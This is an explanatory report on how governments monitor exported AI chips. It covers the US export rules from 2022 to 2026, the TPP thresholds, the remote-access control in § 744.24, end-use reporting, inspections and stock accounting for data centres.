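# Monitoring where AI chips go: end-use reporting, buyer inspections and information sharing between states

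## What has to be checked after an AI chip is exported

AI chips are processors for training and running large artificial intelligence models. The most powerful are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and the United States restricts their export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices such exports, gives the reasons in its 2026 rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. A hostile state with enough of these chips could train models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. American companies design most advanced AI chips, so American rules govern most of the trade in them.

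Whether export restrictions work depends on what happens after delivery. A seller can prove that it shipped a server to a company in Malaysia, but the shipping papers do not show whether the server is still there a year later or who is using it. Officials call the movement of a chip to an unauthorised place, user or use diversion. The end user is the party that finally holds or uses the chip, as opposed to a reseller or shipper along the way, and the end use is what that party needs the computing power for.

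Governments have three main ways to find out whether chips have been diverted: they can require sellers and buyers to report on them, send inspectors to the buyer's data centre, and compare export records with other governments. The model for comparing records is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime whose member states agree common control lists for arms and dual-use goods and tell each other about certain exports and refusals. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, define verification as obtaining information that determines, "with a high degree of confidence", whether a violation has occurred.

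### From the designer to the data centre

One example is the H200, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA designs but does not manufacture. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon, and a packaging step then joins the silicon to its memory.

US rules already impose a check at this stage. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a foundry or packaging company that ships an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. It can overcome the presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS has approved or that meets the conditions for authorisation. Without such a statement, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with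 somewhat higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. These rules matter mainly for little-known designers, whose orders might otherwise pass as weaker chips, rather than for products such as the H200 that everyone in the trade knows are controlled. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS narrowed these options in November 2026 for some designers that it has neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

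The finished H200 then usually goes to a server builder, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which installs it in a server, commonly with seven others. Some builders sell directly to the company that will run the server, while others sell through a distributor. According to Avellar and Grunewald, only a few distributors are large (they name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), and these rarely deal with the final customer. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered across many countries. The reseller delivers to a data centre, whose operator may use the chips itself or rent out their computing power.

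NVIDIA divides its buyers along similar lines in its annual report for fiscal year 2026. Its direct customers include server manufacturers, distributors, cloud companies and some AI developers. Its indirect customers, which buy NVIDIA products through the direct ones, include cloud companies, AI developers, ordinary businesses and public bodies. One direct customer accounted for 22% of the year's revenue. The largest customers in NVIDIA's sales records may therefore be companies that assemble or pass on the chips, and the organisations that run the chips may appear only in those companies' records.

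A chip designer can directly see only its sales to its own customers. It may ask a customer where the servers are going, and may get a true answer, but the next sale is a contract between two other companies. When a reseller in Singapore sells to a data centre in Malaysia, both may never have dealt with NVIDIA. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. "Knowledge" here covers more than certainty. If a deal has suspicious features, which BIS calls red flags, the seller must inquire and may not protect itself by avoiding the information.

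*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way to know who possessed AI chips after export. It also argued that a government that cannot tell one foreign user from another has to apply blanket controls, which burden many harmless buyers with rules meant for a few. Better monitoring could therefore benefit buyers as well as the exporting state, although it would also mean more paperwork and less privacy for them. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, had counted allegations of diverted or missing chips equal in computing power to almost 300,000 NVIDIA H100s.

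### Why US law follows the chip abroad

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction. Whether an AI chip needs one under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules that BIS enforces, depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS reviews each application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, which are one source of the duties to report and admit inspectors.

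The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government authority over three kinds of movement. An export takes a chip out of the United States. A reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer moves it to a new holder or a new use within a single foreign country. A Singaporean reseller that ships an H200 server to Malaysia is reexporting it. If the Malaysian buyer then sells it to another buyer in Malaysia, that sale is an in-country transfer and may need a US licence, even though the server stays in Malaysia and no American is involved.

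How an export application is reviewed can depend on where the chip ships from. Since January 2026, an application to ship an H200 from the United States to a buyer in China gets case-by-case review if it meets certain conditions, but an application to ship the same chip to the same buyer from Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

Most AI chips come from foundries in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. American jurisdiction over them rests largely on the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item within the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major components are such products. Advanced foundries depend on American equipment and design software, and Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's advanced computing version applies to destinations worldwide.

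Two cases in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) illustrate how far US export controls reach, though neither concerned AI chips. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software that its subsidiaries had produced in Germany. The products needed American licences because US-derived equipment formed a major part of the plants and Bosch had "knowledge" that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. It treated the machines as foreign-made, applying a test of origin that customs lawyers use for imports but that is not in the EAR. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the transactions and the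 most the statute allows.

Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's summary of how its export rules apply abroad: "the law follows the goods". A foreign reseller that breaks the rules is liable, and BIS can impose a civil penalty on it without another state's help. Criminal cases are harder, because the Justice Department needs to have the defendant arrested and extradited. Finding the violation may be harder still. To trace a chip through a foreign company's hands, investigators need that company's records and perhaps access to its building. The United States has no general power to search abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald consider such tracing impractical without formal cooperation between the governments concerned.

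### Which chips the rules cover

The main US measure of a chip's power is total processing performance, or TPP. The EAR define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist mostly of such steps. The industry counts each one as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and the formula includes it because a chip can typically perform twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

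For the H200, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the value without the shortcut, which is half as large, about 989.5 trillion. The calculation is then:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. The main threshold for control is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

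A second test covers smaller chips with high performance for their size. A chip meets it if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it falls into the same category as the H200 despite its modest speed. Without such a test, a buyer could get around the limit on large chips by combining many small ones. The EAR list chips that meet either test under entry 3A090.a, and certain less capable chips under a lower category, 3A090.b.

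Total processing performance (TPP) is a property of a chip's design, so a laboratory can check it once, before shipment. The chip's holder, location and use can all change afterwards.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the present controls, aimed mainly at China, on 7 October 2022. BIS said they restricted exports of certain advanced chips, transactions for supercomputers, and dealings with certain companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. The controls also covered chipmaking equipment.

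A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition of a controlled chip, effective 17 November 2023. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of additional countries that it suspected of serving as routes to China. The requirement began to depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. A company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips even when it installs them elsewhere. BIS had to confirm this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). D:5 is the code for the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

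The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for the most capable chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with easy terms for close allies and a presumption of denial for China and others. Industry and several allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS never enforced it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The foundry rule described above, which dates from the day after the Diffusion Rule, remained in force.

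On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports to China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test samples of each shipment before it leaves. The buyer has to screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. When almost every application was refused, finding an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence of diversion. Now an inspector would also need to know whether the chip was exported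 under a licence and whether its holder is the buyer named on the application.

The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier, narrower list of destinations that need a licence. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that list, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI", which an executive order has substituted for "AI" in federal documents.) The Commerce Department says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may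 respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing.

As a result, two identical servers in neighbouring buildings in Kuala Lumpur can have different records. One may have arrived under a licence with conditions, and the other under the exemption for American companies, with a report from the seller. A third server, in a country outside the licensing list, could have needed neither, as long as its buyer and use raised no separate concern.

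### The argument for monitoring

Supporters of monitoring hold that governments can combine reports, visits and shared records to find out whether exported chips are still with their authorised users. Avellar and Grunewald regard a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. A government that wants to vouch for every chip needs considerably more from monitoring. The argument depends on the same six premises under either standard, but they must hold for nearly every chip under the stricter one and only for a good share of chips under the looser one.

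1. Every transfer enters a record. This includes the first export and each later reexport or in-country transfer, down to a resale between two firms in the same city.

2. The record names the real user and the real use. The company on the form is the one that controls the chip, and it uses the computing power for the declared purpose.

3. A visit can confirm the record. An inspector in the data centre can establish that the machines in the racks are genuine and are the ones on the list.

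4. Inspectors visit enough sites, and return often enough, for the result to hold between visits.

5. States share enough for mismatches to show. If one government's files show that a hundred servers left for a neighbouring country and the neighbour's files show sixty arriving, somebody is in a position to compare the two.

6. A mismatch has consequences. An authority investigates it and, where it finds a violation, penalises those responsible or stops further sales to them.

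## Location, end user and end use as separate facts

A complete record of an exported AI chip includes where the chip is, who controls it and what they use it for. Avellar and Grunewald categorise monitoring methods in a similar way. End-location verification checks whether chips remain in authorised places or countries. End-user verification checks whether the companies that acquire or gain access to computing power are legitimate. End-use verification checks whether anyone is using that power for a prohibited purpose.

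Location is the building where a chip with a given serial number sits on a given day. The end user is a company, and US rules also take account of who owns it, up to its ultimate parent company. End use is the work the chips do and the customers who benefit from it. A chip has to be physically transported to change its location, but a share sale can put it under new control overnight, and a new customer account can change its use within minutes, without anyone touching the server.

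Suppose that BIS has licensed a Malaysian company to run an H200 server in Johor for Malaysian customers. Later events can make any part of that record wrong while the rest stays right:

| Event | Location | End user | End use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company moves the server to its own site in Thailand and keeps the same customers | Differs | Matches | Matches |
| A Chinese group buys the company and changes nothing else | Matches | Differs | Matches |
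| The company rents the server to a developer based in China | Matches | Matches | Differs |
| The company sells the server to a laboratory in China | Differs | Differs | Differs |

A mismatch is not always a violation. For example, BIS may have approved the move to Thailand, and a single rented server is far too small to trigger the newest US control on renting.

The line between end user and end use is partly a matter of convention. Avellar and Grunewald count a cloud customer as an end user because it has access to the chips, while BIS treats renting out the chips as the operator's end use. Under either definition, anyone checking a rented chip must identify at least two companies, the operator and the customer.

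### A licence that depends on the country

Location is the simplest basis for a licence, and the November 2026 requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil uses it. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Even this requirement depends partly on the end user, because it excludes American-owned companies. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result as a two-tier market. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google can keep buying chips without a licence, while local operators and those from other foreign countries have to apply for one. Singapore's ministries for digital development and for trade responded that they were discussing the rule's scope with American officials and looking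 for ways to secure "trusted access for Singapore companies". They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' export controls.

A country-wide requirement is a blanket control of the kind CNAS described. The exclusion eases it for American-owned buyers, on the assumption that they are less likely to divert chips. That is plausible, since US authorities have direct jurisdiction over an American parent company. But a buyer's ownership does not determine who rents its chips, which the rule leaves to a separate control.

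### Chinese-owned companies outside China

A chip can be at its declared address, held by the company on the invoice, and still have an unauthorised end user. The 2023 licence requirement applies to Chinese companies abroad and to any buyer whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. After May 2025, sellers and officials disagreed about whether the requirement still applied.

The dispute arose from how BIS rearranged its regulations. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, BIS first placed the 2023 requirement in § 744.23 of the EAR, as a control on particular end users. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most capable chips, and products containing them, to another section, where it became part of the new worldwide licensing system. After BIS announced that it would not enforce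 the Diffusion Rule, a reseller with an order from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary had to decide whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, took the position that the requirement still applied. One could argue that it no longer did in practice, because its text now stood among provisions that BIS had promised not to enforce. According to the guidance, that promise covered only the burdens the Diffusion Rule had created, and this requirement was older. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that questions from industry prompted the guidance. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also applied to products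 containing the chips, such as servers.

BIS had the better legal argument. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) points out that the non-enforcement policy neither rescinded the Diffusion Rule nor changed any licence requirement from before 2025. The firm also acknowledges that confusion about the policy could have led companies to break the rules by accident, and BIS took a year to clear this up. Shortly before the guidance appeared, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress that the policy required. Baker McKenzie (2026), in a client alert in Japanese, notes that this finding did not affect the older licence requirements.

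Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese-owned companies bought abroad during that year. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites a Reuters report in which one person in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. NVIDIA told Reuters that the guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. NVIDIA was therefore unlikely to have misunderstood the requirement, but resellers further down the chain may never have seen the letter.

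BIS allowed "bona fide" operators of data centres that were already using such chips, and were otherwise complying with the EAR, to continue to use, store, service or dispose of them until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) confirms that this includes data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. The permission matters because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids people to go on dealing with an item once they know that it was part of a violation. The Japanese alert from Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and that the term could cover several businesses involved in the same data centre. It advises operators to reassess their obligations whenever they take on a new customer, expand capacity or change their services. For past sales, BIS directed companies to its procedure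 for disclosing their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig reads as a possible sign of closer enforcement.

An inspector visiting one of these data centres might have found every chip in its rack and every serial number correct without learning whether the sale was lawful. That depended on who owned the buyer, which the inspector would have to look up in company records, perhaps in a different country. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), which concerns a separate BIS rule on affiliates of listed companies, warns that the European Union's data protection regulation and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS requires. The headquarters test is simpler than the affiliates rule because the seller has to identify one ultimate parent rather than add up the stakes of several listed owners, but the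 same laws could also restrict the search for that parent.

### Chips that stay in place while their users are elsewhere

An AI developer can rent chips in another country's data centre and use them over a network. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014.

An export ordinarily involves something controlled passing to someone abroad, whereas a cloud customer receives the output of chips that stay where they are. BIS reasoned similarly about software on American servers. Foreigners could use it remotely without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that, before the new rule, US export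 controls did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which the chips could not be sent without a licence.

BIS had some leverage over what cloud customers did with the chips. Under a policy it announced in May 2025, it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that this applied even if no export violation had occurred. However, the policy threatened particular companies, and ordinary commercial renting remained outside the licensing system.

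Megaspeed, a Singapore company, became the best-known example. Garekar reports that it bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies, and that authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating it. Garekar writes that before November 2026 it was not illegal for such data centres to provide computing power to Chinese technology companies. The new rule makes some assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

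### How § 744.24 works

The new control, § 744.24 of the EAR, applies the licence requirement to the hardware and leaves the 2009 opinion partly intact. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across the chips involved. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

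BIS may have chosen this route because its power over remote access itself is uncertain. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many see as a gap in the agency's authority. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would close the gap by letting BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items.

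A seller that ignores red flags about a data centre's customers can be liable, but this depends on its "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. If the data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator may need its own licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. The EAR treat this change of use as a transfer, although the servers have not moved. A reexporter with knowledge of the prohibited use also cannot rely on the *de minimis* rules, which exempt some foreign-made products with only a little controlled American content.

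Chips for "commercial recommender systems" do not need a licence under this control. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or posts to show each person, and the government considers the systems less of a security threat. The exemption makes the rule depend narrowly on end use. It applies if a Chinese customer rents chips to rank videos, but not if the same customer rents the same chips to train a language model.

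Data centres that were already providing a significant volume of computing power to the companies concerned when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The deadline may also apply to an operator that benefited from the May reprieve, because that reprieve covered how the chips had arrived, not who now uses them.

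The H200's TPP of 15,832 gives a sense of what the threshold means in practice:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator therefore crosses the threshold when it provides the computing power of 758 H200s, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. AMD's MI325X is more powerful. BIS's January 2026 rule on exports to China gives it as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000 (BIS 2026). Even at 21,000 each, 571 chips would total 11,991,000, just short of the threshold, so an operator needs at least 572.

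The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country 790 million TPP over a set period. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The new threshold for remote access is about 1.5% of that allowance.

The threshold also applies across linked data centres, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a customer can use 400 H200s at each of two sites, each site supplies 6,332,800 TPP, well under the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12,665,600 TPP and the operator needs a licence. The threshold does not appear to apply to the combined capacity that a customer rents from unconnected operators, and no single operator could calculate that total.

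TPP measures speed, so the threshold reflects a customer's computing capacity, not how much work the chips do over time. A customer with 700 H200s for a year would get far more computing done than one with 800 for a week, but only the second customer exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

### Arguments over the remote-access rule

The government presents § 744.24 as a logical extension of the control on overseas subsidiaries. If a Chinese company needs a licence to buy 758 H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, letting it rent the same number in a neighbouring data centre without one would make little sense. BIS (2026) adds in its press release that advances in cloud computing have made it easier for users in countries that cannot freely import powerful American chips to use them.

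Owned and rented chips are close substitutes for training a model, but the supplier keeps more control over rented ones because an operator can cut off a tenant and record how much capacity it uses. A government might reasonably prefer a Chinese developer to rent from a cooperative foreign operator than to own the servers. Case-by-case review allows for this, although the rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

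The main worry in South-East Asia is about investment. Within a day of the announcement, Garekar suggested that the rule could end the region's data centre boom. But operators whose Chinese customers stay below the threshold can carry on without a licence under this control. Those above it face a more immediate problem, since they have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership and keep that information up to date as companies change hands.

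The threshold may also be awkward to apply. Operators with several sites must decide whether their networks make the sites count as linked, and Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. An operator that relies on the recommender exemption also has to know what its customer is running, which many customers would regard as confidential.

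Another criticism concerns who wrote the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council did. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. BIS must now interpret and enforce definitions it did not draft, though outside authorship does not make the rule wrong.

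### What visits, documents and usage records can establish

On-site inspections are best suited to establishing location. If inspectors have a list of serial numbers and can confirm that the machines are genuine, they can show that the chips were in the building that day. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective for this purpose. Inspectors may also learn which company runs the site, but they cannot identify its ultimate parent by looking at the servers. They cannot see the end use either, because a rack of H200s looks much the same whether it is serving a local bank or a developer in China.

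Documents are the main evidence of who the end user is. If accurate and complete, company filings and shareholder registers can reveal a Chinese parent that no inspection would uncover. Avellar and Grunewald consider thorough checks on buyers useful before an export but unsuitable for continuous monitoring. They trust shipping documents less as proof of location, since people can forge them. To check end use, a seller can compare a buyer's declaration with its known line of business. This may expose an implausible claim, such as a small property company ordering hundreds of servers for AI research, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low.

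A usage record is a cloud provider's account of how much computing capacity it assigned to each customer and when. An audit of these records comes closest to testing what § 744.24 covers, because it can show whether a customer had the use of more than 12,000,000 TPP. Avellar and Grunewald describe such audits as new to export control, moderately effective and relatively invasive. The records name an account holder, so the auditor still needs ownership documents to find out whether the company behind the account is Chinese. The records also measure only capacity, so the auditor cannot tell from them alone whether the customer was running an exempt recommender system or training a language model.

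## What sellers and buyers must report, and how customers are checked

Usage records, stock lists and sales contracts are private, so a government sees them only if a company hands them over. US law requires companies to report some of this information to BIS. Sellers file most of these reports, usually at or before the sale, and few buyers have to report what happens to the chips afterwards. The premise that every transfer is recorded is therefore weakest for chips that are transferred again after the first sale. Whether the record names the real user depends on how well sellers and BIS check the customer.

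### The existing reports

| Report | Who files it | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | The buyer, usually through the seller | Before the sale | Who will hold the chips and what for |
| Export filing | The exporter or its freight forwarder | Before the goods leave the United States | Parties, quantity, destination |
| H200 certifications | The exporter | Before export to China or Macau | The buyer's remote customers, customer checks and site security |
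| Foundry report | The foundry | Every quarter | Designer, chip models, quantities, vetting form |
| Validated data centre report | The data centre's operator | Every six months | Report backed by a compulsory inventory log |
| Report on sales to American-owned buyers | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | As a condition of selling without a licence | Sales in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |

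An end-user statement is only the buyer's own claim, but an auditor can compare it with other documents, the most useful of which is the export filing. Before a server leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must enter the shipment in the government's Automated Export System, which issues a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection can consult the entry. The government keeps it from the public for commercial and security reasons.

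In the audit that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the auditor takes a random sample of chips and checks that the licence, purchase order, invoice, end-user statement and export filing agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then compares the carrier's tracking data and the waybill with the warehouse's record of what arrived. If the waybill lists 30 servers and the warehouse log lists 26, someone must explain the difference. BIS already has the authority to carry out such reviews, although Avellar and Grunewald consider it unclear how systematically it does so. They expect the method to work against people of low to moderate sophistication, and mainly for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries.

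The export filing covers only goods leaving the United States. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan is subject to the EAR but generates no entry in the Automated Export System. Japan is not on the list of destinations that need a licence, so there may be no licence application either. The companies and the customs authorities in Taiwan and Japan will have papers on the shipment, but BIS would have to ask for them.

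BIS requires far more for H200s and similar chips bound for China. Under its January 2026 rule, the exporter must list every intended remote customer that is located in, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. It must also describe the site's physical security and the checks the buyer will use to keep military and blacklisted users off the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to users not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. An application without these certifications, or a commitment to supply them before export, goes back to the presumption of denial.

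The exporter cannot see most of these matters for itself. It gets the customer list and the description of the checks from the buyer and certifies them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts by any methods it thinks appropriate. Even an accurate list can go out of date, because it is written before the servers arrive and names the customers the buyer expects to serve. The rule sets no timetable for updating the list, although BIS could add one as a condition of a particular licence.

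Foundries must also report some of their sales, under § 743.9 of the EAR, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*. As of December 2025, the section requires a quarterly report from any foundry that makes controlled AI chips for an "authorized" designer, meaning one that meets conditions set out in the rules. The report must include the designer's name, address and a contact, the chip models and number sold to the designer that quarter, and a completed customer-vetting form. The reporting quarters end with January, April, July and October, and the foundry then has 30 days to file.

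The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted these reports because it had seen Chinese and other buyers use shell companies and intermediaries to get around the controls. It says the reports are meant to show it more about newer customers in particular. A foundry can therefore leave out sales to authorised designers that BIS has also approved by name. The reports may help BIS spot an unknown company ordering large numbers of powerful chips. They do little to help it follow chips from an established designer to a data centre, because they do not include serial numbers or the names of the designer's customers.

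Operators with Data Center Validated End User status must keep inventory logs and report every six months, which is the most useful duty for monitoring. In return, BIS approves them in advance, so their suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment. The log tells an inspector which machines should be in the building. But a company takes on this duty only if it applies for the status, and one that plans to divert chips has a strong reason not to apply. Avellar and Grunewald note that the recordkeeping rules for everyone else do not cover inventory logs.

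The newest reporting requirement comes from the November 2026 rule, which exempts American-owned buyers in five countries from the licence requirement if the seller files a report. Morrison Foerster lists reexporters and in-country transferors, as well as exporters, among those who must report. A Singaporean reseller that delivers servers to an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore therefore has to report, even though the sale takes place within one country. If the cloud company later sells the servers to a Singaporean firm, the exemption no longer applies and the new sale needs a licence. A lawful change of holder should in principle leave some record at BIS in these five countries, but it may leave none in much of the rest of the world.

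### A stock account for one buyer

A company that wants to know how much stock it should have can calculate it from what came in and what went out. The same sum works for AI chips:

chips that should be on site = opening stock + receipts − transfers − retirements

A hypothetical company runs a data centre in Osaka. On 1 January it has 800 H200s in 100 servers, with eight chips in each. Over the next six months it buys 30 more servers, sells eight servers to another Japanese company and scraps two.

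| Entry | Chips | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 800 | The company's own inventory |
| Receipts | +240 | Export filing if shipped from the United States, otherwise the suppliers' papers |
| Transfers | −64 | The sales papers of the two companies |
| Retirements | −16 | The company's own papers and the recycler's |
| Should be on site, 30 June | 960 | |

An inspector who had this account and counted 960 chips on 30 June could be fairly satisfied, but BIS would not have the account. Even if every one of the company's chips had left the United States with an export filing, the filings would total 800 + 240 = 1,040. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records of this kind show cumulative shipments, not what is on site now. An inspector relying on the filings would therefore find the data centre 80 chips short.

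The company could produce an invoice for 64 chips and a recycler's receipt for 16. Both might be genuine, or they might be fakes made to hide the shipment of all 80 chips to China. To test the invoice, BIS would have to find the second company and inspect its stock. If that company has sold 40 of the 64 chips to a third, BIS would have to find the third company and inspect its stock too.

No current rule requires either company to report the sale to BIS if the second company is not Chinese-owned and nothing suggests a prohibited use. The second company would then have 64 chips in its racks with no export filing in its name, and an inspector who found them might suspect diversion when nothing unlawful had happened. Retirements also go unreported, but a sale is harder to check because the other company holds half the evidence.

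In Malaysia a comparable sale would need a licence, or a report if the buyer was American-owned. That fills part of the gap, but a licence records what BIS has permitted, and the parties may deliver fewer chips or cancel the sale. If BIS licenses a transfer of 64 chips and the seller delivers only 40, BIS's account for the seller will be 24 chips too low, unless the licence required the seller to confirm delivery.

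A correct total can also hide changes. Faulty chips go back to the manufacturer, and replacements arrive with different serial numbers. If the Osaka company swaps eight chips this way, it still has 960, but eight of them are not on the original list. The inspector would get the same total if the company had sold eight working chips and put broken ones in their place. A stock account therefore needs a list of serial numbers that is updated for repairs as well as sales.

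### What a seller is expected to know

In a know-your-customer check, a seller investigates who owns and controls a buyer and what the buyer does. The EAR give sellers a strong reason to do this, because liability often depends on "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

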